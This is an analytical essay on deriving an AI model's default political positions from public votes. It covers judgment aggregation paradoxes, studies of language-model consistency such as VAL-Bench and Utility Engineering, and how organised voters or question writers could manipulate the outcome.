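Some texts reached conclusions that the model had not believed, and training on those texts made the model believe the conclusions more. In societies of 15 authors who disagreed a lot and wrote only about close pairs, the violation rate fell from about 15% to less than 4%. More training on the authors' original texts did not lower the rate by a comparable amount. The models' beliefs changed mostly early on and then stabilized.

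*Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, the researchers' own summary on DebateLab@KIT, also reports a result from a second paper. When a model acquired a new belief, it revised its other beliefs rationally only if it also trained on its own texts. If this holds for larger models, a company could teach its model that petrol fumes are harmless, but without that extra training the model might still support the ban because of the fumes.

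Because the world is artificial, the researchers know exactly what every author believed and can see contradictions appear that no author held. But the experiment can't show how much of a commercial chatbot's inconsistency has this cause, which Betz and Richardson call an open question. Their language includes no values, evidence, or true heights, so the experiment also can't show whether the repaired beliefs were more accurate.

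One of their own examples points to other causes. An older language model placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Hardly anyone has written that Paris is north of Warsaw, so the model is unlikely to have got this from following the majority of authors.

The experiment also covers only the stage in which a model learns from texts. A company that trained its model on an electorate's votes would do so at a later stage. Applying the result to that later stage is an inference, but a reasonable one, because in the ideal case the rewards in RLHF also follow the vote on each question separately.

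### The same question in different words

Most tests of real models measure sensitivity to wording, which is a different problem. If a model answers "yes" both to "Should the city ban petrol cars?" and to "Should the city go on allowing petrol cars?", it has given two conflicting answers to one question. A model whose answers match the three car-ban majorities could pass every such test, because rewording a question would not change its answer.

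For *VAL-Bench*, the largest such test, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) collected sections of Wikipedia with headings such as "Criticism" and had a language model turn each dispute into two prompts, one for each side. This gave 114,745 pairs. In one pair, one prompt is to explain why the model believes that sweatshops are bad for workers, and the other is to explain why it believes that they are a necessary part of development.

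Another model grades how far the two answers agree, from −2 to +2. A pair gets 0 if the tested model refuses one prompt and +2 if it refuses both. Gupta and colleagues convert the average grade into a score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Score | Pairs with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 57.4 | 3.0% |
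| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 42.9 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before any later training | 7.4 | 0.3% |

All of these models are now out of date, but the differences between them are large. Gupta and colleagues think that refusals explain much of the variation. That fits Claude Haiku 3.5, which got about 30 of its 69 points from pairs with a refusal, but not Claude Sonnet 4, which still averaged about 69 on the pairs where it answered both prompts. However, in almost a third of its pairs, at least one of Sonnet 4's answers said there was too little information to judge. Reasoning before answering helped the Qwen models a lot but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

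A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has contradictory default positions. In each prompt, the user asks the model to explain a particular view, not to give its default one. GPT-5 may have written what the user asked for, as a speechwriter would. VAL-Bench is better evidence of how easily a leading question moves a model away from its default.

Other changes in the prompt can also affect a model's positions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. On some issues, such as the blockade of Qatar, none of the five prompting methods tested changed the models' positions.

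Larger models are not always more consistent. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared models of different sizes within four families and found that political consistency across prompts improved with size only in the DeepSeek family. The researchers suggest that the models they could run on their own computers may have been too small to show an effect. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that models' broad political tendencies stayed fairly stable through long role-playing conversations, but a model can lean the same way throughout and still hold conflicting positions.

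### Questions that depend on each other

Testing for contradictions between different propositions is harder, because the tester must first establish which answers conflict. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, translated models' answers into logical formulas to find such conflicts. They wrote four moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a dying mother with dementia that her husband is dead. For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three schools of ethics and compared a model's answers within each school.

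The headline contradiction rate of 78% is the highest the study found, and it comes from the dementia case under duty-based ethics. Across all four dilemmas, the rate averaged 25% for duty-based ethics and 22% for utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results. The study used only 36 prompts and three fairly small models.

Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In one example, a model first answered that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions differ in meaning. But both answers could be true, so they are consistent in the sense used in judgment aggregation. In a more convincing example, a model said that a library system must share its money evenly between branches, and later that favouring the busiest branches could be justified.

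*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) has a cleaner test, because the links between its questions are simple arithmetic. The researchers asked models how much emphasis each of four parties placed on an issue, and separately which party placed the most and which the least. When a model's ratings differed between parties, its direct answers matched those ratings on the top party 86% of the time and on the bottom party 78% of the time. The paper doesn't treat the 86% figure as proof of self-contradiction. Giving the models the relevant facts reduced the disagreement, which suggests that some of it came from ignorance. The questions were about the parties' positions, not the models' own.

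In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared models' positions on general proposals with their votes on actual laws. Sixty-six models answered the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that compares voters' views with candidates'. Nine leading models also voted on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, after reading the government's official summaries. One refused to vote almost every time, which left eight to compare.

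The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but agreed with the Centre party 22 points more on the referendums. How far left a model stood on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak link. Grok voted yes in only 3 of 48 votes and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate.

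None of this is strictly contradictory, because someone can favour climate protection and still dislike a particular climate law. But a company that lets the public write general principles for a model may find that the model doesn't reach the policies those principles support.

Barmettler also found that GPT-5.4 agreed with the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referendums. Many of the results may have been in its training data. A model that follows referendum results this closely is nearly applying issue-by-issue majority, so it would repeat any contradiction among those results.

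### Preferences that form a ranking

The most optimistic results come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They made 23 models choose which of two possible events they preferred. The pairs came from a set of 500 events, ranging from receiving a kayak to a national carbon tax. The researchers repeated each choice with the options reversed, then looked for a set of scores, or *utilities*, that would explain all the choices.

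Such scores explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles like those in Condorcet's paradox fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce 25%.

This shows that large models can avoid the contradictions that arise in rankings, but many political contradictions are of a different kind. A model could give high scores to lower taxes, higher spending and no new borrowing, and rank all three consistently, but the scores don't show whether a government could do all three at once.

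Mazeika and colleagues also scored 150 US policy proposals and compared the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages, whose preferences another language model had simulated. Most of the models were close together on the left. The researchers then tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data, had a language model answer for each one, and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens did.

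After this training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test comparisons, up from 73.2%. Mazeika and colleagues write that political bias was "visibly reduced", based on the model's new position on their map of political preferences.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a way of setting a model's positions from public opinion. No citizens took part, so the result depends on how well a language model can imitate them. The model was also trained to match the vote on each pair of options separately. Those votes could form cycles, and the model could then agree with every majority only by reproducing the cycles.

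Critics have questioned whether the preferences are real. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined the finding that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. The model again favoured some countries over others when they forced it to choose, but when they added the option "no preference", it chose that option every time. This is a strong objection to the claim about lives, where most people would expect a neutral answer. It is a weaker objection to claims about policies, because a model might still prefer one policy to another even when it can answer "no preference".

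*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found consistent rankings in seven newer models. A model's scores predicted 92% of the policy choices that the researchers had held back. But the rankings had no effect on the quality of the models' writing. Prompts told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked highly over work done for one it ranked low only 51% of the time. Urging the models to try harder produced the better text 77% of the time. For default positions, what a model says matters more than what motivates it, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a ranking built from forced choices will predict what the model writes in an ordinary conversation.

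None of these studies trained a model on the votes of a real electorate and then asked it about the linked questions. The evidence suggests that more capable models are less swayed by how someone poses a question and have more orderly preferences. It gives much less reason to expect them to resolve a conflict between majorities.

### Who chooses the repair?

Suppose self-training did work on a large model, and the model had learned the car-ban city's votes as degrees of belief. It would be 65% sure that the cars do serious harm, 55% sure that serious harm is enough reason for a ban, and 80% sure that the city should not ban them. By Betz and Richardson's measure, these beliefs fail by 20 points, because the two lowest add up to 120%. Lowering any one of the three far enough would make them pass.

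| Belief that gives way | Change needed | Resulting position |
|---|---|---|
| The cars do serious harm | 65% to 45% | Bloc C: no serious harm, no ban |
| Serious harm is enough reason | 55% to 35% | Bloc B: serious harm, no ban |
| The city should not ban the cars | 80% to 45% | Bloc A: ban the cars |

The changes in the first two rows are equally large, so this measure of consistency gives no reason to prefer either. The distance-based rule would select the second row, but self-training doesn't include that kind of rule.

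Which belief the model gave up would depend on the arguments it happened to write. If it started from its two strongest beliefs, that there should be no ban and that the harm is serious, it would conclude that serious harm is not enough reason to ban the cars. But people usually argue from reasons to policies. A model that had picked up this habit would be more likely to write that the harm is serious, that serious harm is enough reason for a ban, and that the city should therefore ban the cars. It would then move towards a policy that 80% of voters oppose, only because people tend to argue in that order. This goes beyond the experiment, which had no reasons or policies in it, but the same procedure could plausibly lead to either result.

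The voters would not have chosen between these outcomes, and the company might not know there had been a choice. Its engineers would have decided how to pick the starting statements, which texts to keep and when to stop, probably without thinking about petrol cars. In Betz and Richardson's experiment, the models with the most inconsistent beliefs moved furthest from their original beliefs. If the same happened with an electorate's votes, the model would depart most from public opinion where the public's majorities conflicted most.

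A model that reasons before it answers could make such repairs separately in each conversation. A user who asked about the two reasons first might be told that the city should ban the cars, because the model would try to stay consistent with its earlier answers. A user who asked about the ban first might be told the opposite. Each conversation would be consistent, but the two users would get different positions from the same model.

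One can defend letting the model decide. People resolve contradictions in their own opinions by thinking them through, and on a factual question such as the fumes, a capable model that weighed the evidence could well do better than any formula for combining votes. But the defence is weak where health conflicts with freedom, because the public was consulted to keep the company and its model from settling that conflict.

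A company could keep the benefits of self-training without handing over this choice. It could settle the conflicts between majorities by a rule announced in advance, train the model on the resulting positions, and use self-training only to extend them to questions that nobody had voted on. It could then ask the model all the original questions again to check whether any of the settled positions had changed.

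## Can organised groups or the authors of the questions steer the result?

When a company announces its rule in advance, voters can work out how their answers will affect the model, and some will see that they would benefit from answering falsely. Suppose the car-ban city uses the premise-based procedure. Bloc C opposes the ban because it thinks the cars do no serious harm, but it accepts that serious harm would be enough reason for one. That honest answer helps the ban pass. If bloc C members who make up 6% of the electorate deny "enough reason" instead, support for that premise falls from 55% to 49%, and the model opposes the ban.

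A consistency check wouldn't catch them, because someone can deny the harm, deny that harm would be enough reason for a ban, and oppose the ban without contradicting themselves. Bloc B could defeat the ban in the same way by denying the harm, but that would take 16 points instead of six.

### When lying pays

Dietrich and List say that a voter has an *opportunity to manipulate* an issue if the group's answer differs from the voter's own and the voter could move it towards their own by misreporting. They prove that if a rule accepts every combination of consistent answers and never gives anyone such an opportunity, it must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

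If reinforcement monotonicity fails, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a view on the issue itself. In the earlier budget example, the average deficit target was 1.7% of GDP. The first bloc, which wants a balanced budget, could claim to want revenue of 55% and spending of 50%, and the average deficit would fall to zero. The median deficit was already zero, so the bloc would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used.

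If independence fails, voters can sometimes get their way on one issue by misreporting their view on another. The distance-based rule makes the model reject the principle that serious harm is enough reason for a ban. Suppose that members of bloc A worth 11 points care most about getting this principle accepted. They can pretend to share bloc C's views, denying the harm and opposing the ban. Support for "serious harm" then falls to 54%, below the 55% for "enough reason", so the rule rejects the claim of serious harm and accepts the principle.

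When three or more issues are linked, independence is incompatible with the other requirements. Dietrich and List conclude that, on such issues, no rule that accepts all consistent answers can also guarantee consistent results, treat voters equally, stay neutral between two opposing camps and prevent manipulation. Medians and issue-by-issue majorities prevent manipulation, but they can produce inconsistent results.

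Dietrich and List note that voters who could change the result by lying may not do so, because they may not know enough about other people's answers or may care about telling the truth. In an earlier paper, *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), they also distinguished voters who care about the reasons from voters who care only about the outcome. The premise-based procedure gives the first group no incentive to lie, because the vote on each reason depends only on answers about that reason, but it does give the second group an incentive. The conclusion-based procedure gives the second group no incentive to lie, and Dietrich and List found it less vulnerable overall.

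If all voters care only about the outcome and vote strategically, the two procedures lead to the same decision. Everyone who opposes the ban rejects both reasons and everyone who wants it accepts both, so the vote on the reasons becomes a vote on the ban. In the car-ban city, 20% of voters would then accept each reason. The model would oppose the ban but also deny that petrol cars do serious harm, even though 65% of voters believe they do. Voting on reasons is therefore more accurate only if voters answer honestly, which campaign groups may not do because they usually care about outcomes.

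### How large a group would have to be

In a large electorate, one person's lie rarely changes the result, so an organised group is the more practical danger. Slavkovik describes a related problem called *bribery*: finding the smallest number of people whose answers someone would have to change to get a particular result. In the car-ban city, that number depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Position on the ban | Share of voters who must change their answers to reverse it |
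|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | For | Just over 5% |
| Distance-based rule | Against | Just over 13% |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Against | Just over 30% |

The middle figure is 13% because the distance-based rule selects the largest bloc's views when everyone holds the views of one of the three blocs. Bloc A has a fifth of the city and would need just over a third to be the largest.

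In a consultation of 1,000 people, 5% is only 50 people. If anyone can sign up, a group can add new participants instead of changing existing participants' answers. If 550 of the 1,000 accept "enough reason", 101 new participants who deny it would reverse the majority.

People who rank a model's answers can also manipulate the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two versions of RLHF designed for people who disagree, and proves that both sometimes reward dishonest rankings. Under one version, a single dishonest participant can, in the worst case, leave the group with a model that is almost useless to it when a nearly ideal one was available. This result doesn't show how much damage a dishonest participant would do in an ordinary dataset.

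### Choosing the questions

Whoever writes the questions may be able to steer the result even if everyone answers honestly. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree.

| Proposition | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
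| Prices will rise | Yes | No | No | No |
| The economy will grow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Growth will make prices rise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The chair takes the question about prices off the agenda and puts the other two to a vote. Both pass, and together they imply that prices will rise. A company that wanted its model to support the car ban could do the same by asking about the two reasons but not about the ban itself.

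The company could also defeat the ban without dropping the reasons. Slavkovik mentions *bundling attacks*, in which someone combines several issues into one. Suppose the company asks voters a single question: "Do the cars do serious harm, and is that enough reason to ban them?" Only bloc A says yes, so the premise-based procedure rejects the ban with 80% against.

Even two fair-looking lists of questions can give different results. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. A committee of three considers whether the parliament should move and whether the government should. One member would move both, another only the parliament, and the third only the government. A third question, based on a motion in the real debate, is whether the two institutions should be in the same city.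 Because each must be in either Bonn or Berlin, the answers to any two of these questions settle the third. The majority answers are as follows.

| Questions put to the vote | Parliament | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Move the parliament? Move the government? | Berlin | Berlin |
| Move the parliament? Keep them together? | Berlin | Bonn |
| Move the government? Keep them together? | Bonn | Berlin |

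Two of the three members want to move the parliament, two want to move the government, and two want to separate them. The group therefore adopts a different member's plan depending on which two questions it votes on. Cariani and colleagues argue that when the framing can decide the result, a group has to settle the framing before it votes, and that it is unclear what such a debate would be about. They also show that if the group must answer every question, rules immune to this kind of reframing generally have to treat voters unequally. If the group may leave some questions open, a rule can be immune and still treat voters equally, which is another argument for letting a model stay silent.

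Dietrich's theorems show why better wording can't solve the problem entirely. If the answer to a question must never depend on which other questions are on the list, the rule has to satisfy independence. Dietrich also requires that the choice of questions never reverse a view that all voters share, even one that only follows from their answers. In the car-ban city, for example, everyone implicitly agrees that at least one of the two reasons holds. On almost every agenda, the only rules that meet both requirements and always give complete and consistent results are those that make one voter a dictator.

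The main exceptions are agendas whose questions follow a single order, such as whether a petrol tax should be at least 10, 20 or 30 cents a litre. Anyone who accepts one amount must accept all the lower ones, so taking the majority view on each question works. A company could use such lists for some taxes and spending levels, but hardly for a whole political programme.

### Asking the same question several times

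The distance-based rule is also sensitive to repetition. Suppose the question writers add three reworded versions of "serious harm is enough reason for a ban" to the car-ban questionnaire, for example by asking whether serious harm would justify keeping the cars out, whether it would outweigh drivers' freedom, and whether a ban would be right if the harm were serious. If voters answer all four versions alike, rejecting the principle means overruling four majorities of 55%, which adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the average distance. Rejecting the harm still adds only 0.3, so the model now accepts the principle and denies the harm instead.

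With more copies, the authors can get the ban itself accepted.

| Versions of "serious harm" | Versions of "enough reason" | Cost of rejecting the harm | Cost of rejecting "enough reason" | Cost of accepting the ban | Model adopts the views of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Bloc B |
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Bloc C |
| 3 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Bloc A |

The voters' opinions are the same in every row. On a questionnaire with hundreds of items, a few extra versions of one principle would be easy to miss, and an author could add them without meaning to.

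Repeating a question does not affect the premise-based procedure, because every copy gets the same majority. *A measure of distance between judgment sets* (Duddy and Piggins, 2012) proposes an alternative distance that repetition does not affect either. This distance avoids double counting but selects the ban that 80% of voters oppose.

RLHF has a similar weakness, as the four balanced answers about the ban showed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that a training method's scores should hardly change when someone adds a near-copy of an existing answer, which is stricter than requiring only that the same answer wins. Halpern and colleagues report that the standard method fails this test. A version that gives less weight to answers resembling others passes, provided that people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. The same idea might work for a questionnaire,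 but someone would have to decide how similar two political statements are.

A company can at least limit how far the effects of a question spread by its choice of aggregation rule. In *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016) propose that deciding independent groups of issues separately should give the same result as deciding them all at once. The basic distance-based rule meets this condition, so extra questions about pensions couldn't change the model's view of petrol cars. The minimax rule fails it, because the least satisfied voter may be unhappy about pensions and get a concession on cars.

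### Deciding whose values count

Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys a much wider range of ways to bias an AI system that takes its values from society. The designers could include only their allies, ask loaded questions, or weight groups to their own advantage, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders could hack the system or trick its designers. They could also change the population whose values it measures, in the extreme case by killing people who disagree.

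Baum warns that designers could compare several ethically defensible methods and choose the one most likely to give the result they want. This is more relevant to a chatbot's view of petrol cars than the violent cases in Baum's survey, which concern very powerful future systems. In the car-ban city, a company can defend voting on reasons, voting on the policy or minimising distance, so it could look at the answers first and then pick the method that gives the result it prefers. Baum adds that a biased consultation could give a company's own preferences a false appearance of legitimacy, as sham elections do for authoritarian governments.

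Baum defines manipulation broadly, to include education and honest persuasion, so not all of it is bad. A campaign can change what members of bloc C believe by showing them good evidence about petrol fumes, or change only what they report by telling them to deny "enough reason". The company needs a standard for telling these apart, and Baum argues that it can't take that standard from the vote itself, since the standard helps determine which votes count.

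In 2024, Baum wrote that AI systems based on society's combined values were rare and mostly used for research, so there was little need to protect them from manipulation. Public consultations on other subjects, where the stakes were higher, have been flooded with fake responses. The New York attorney general's report *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the US telecommunications regulator received about internet rules in 2017 were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and a college student on the other side of the debate produced 7.7 million.

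### Safeguards

Choosing participants at random is the best protection against fake or mobilised participants. If a campaign controls 1% of the city's residents, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, usually too few to overturn a 55% majority. With open sign-up, the same campaign could send as many people as it liked. But people selected at random may still answer dishonestly, and activists may be more willing than others to accept an invitation. Random selection also doesn't stop the people who write the questions from steering the result.

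Publishing the draft questions before the vote helps limit the question writers' influence, because critics on each side can look for loaded wording, missing questions and repeated ones. Somebody still has to rule on their objections. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants could add their own statements, which made it harder for the organisers to control the agenda but let organised groups submit copies of the same statement. The researchers merged duplicates, so they had to judge which statements were equivalent.

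Fixing the rule in advance stops the company from choosing among methods once it knows what each would produce. But bloc C can use a published rule to work out exactly which answer to change. The company could withhold running totals until voting ends, but bloc C could often learn from ordinary opinion polls that support for "enough reason" was close to 50%. Publishing the rule still seems better than keeping it secret, because the company already knows everyone's answers and would be free to manipulate the result if the rule were secret.

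The company can also run several rules on the same answers to test how much each position depends on the choice of rule. If every rule gives consistent results, the positions they all share are also consistent, because each rule's result contains all of them. In the car-ban city, the premise-based procedure and the distance-based rule agree only that the cars do serious harm, but with the three extra copies, they agree only that serious harm is enough reason for a ban. Comparing rules is therefore not enough if the questions are biased.

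A better test would also remove questions one at a time and count again. With four versions of "enough reason" on the list, removing any one of them produces a tie between rejecting the harm and rejecting the principle. That would warn the company that its model was about to deny a health risk because the questionnaire had repeated a different question so often.
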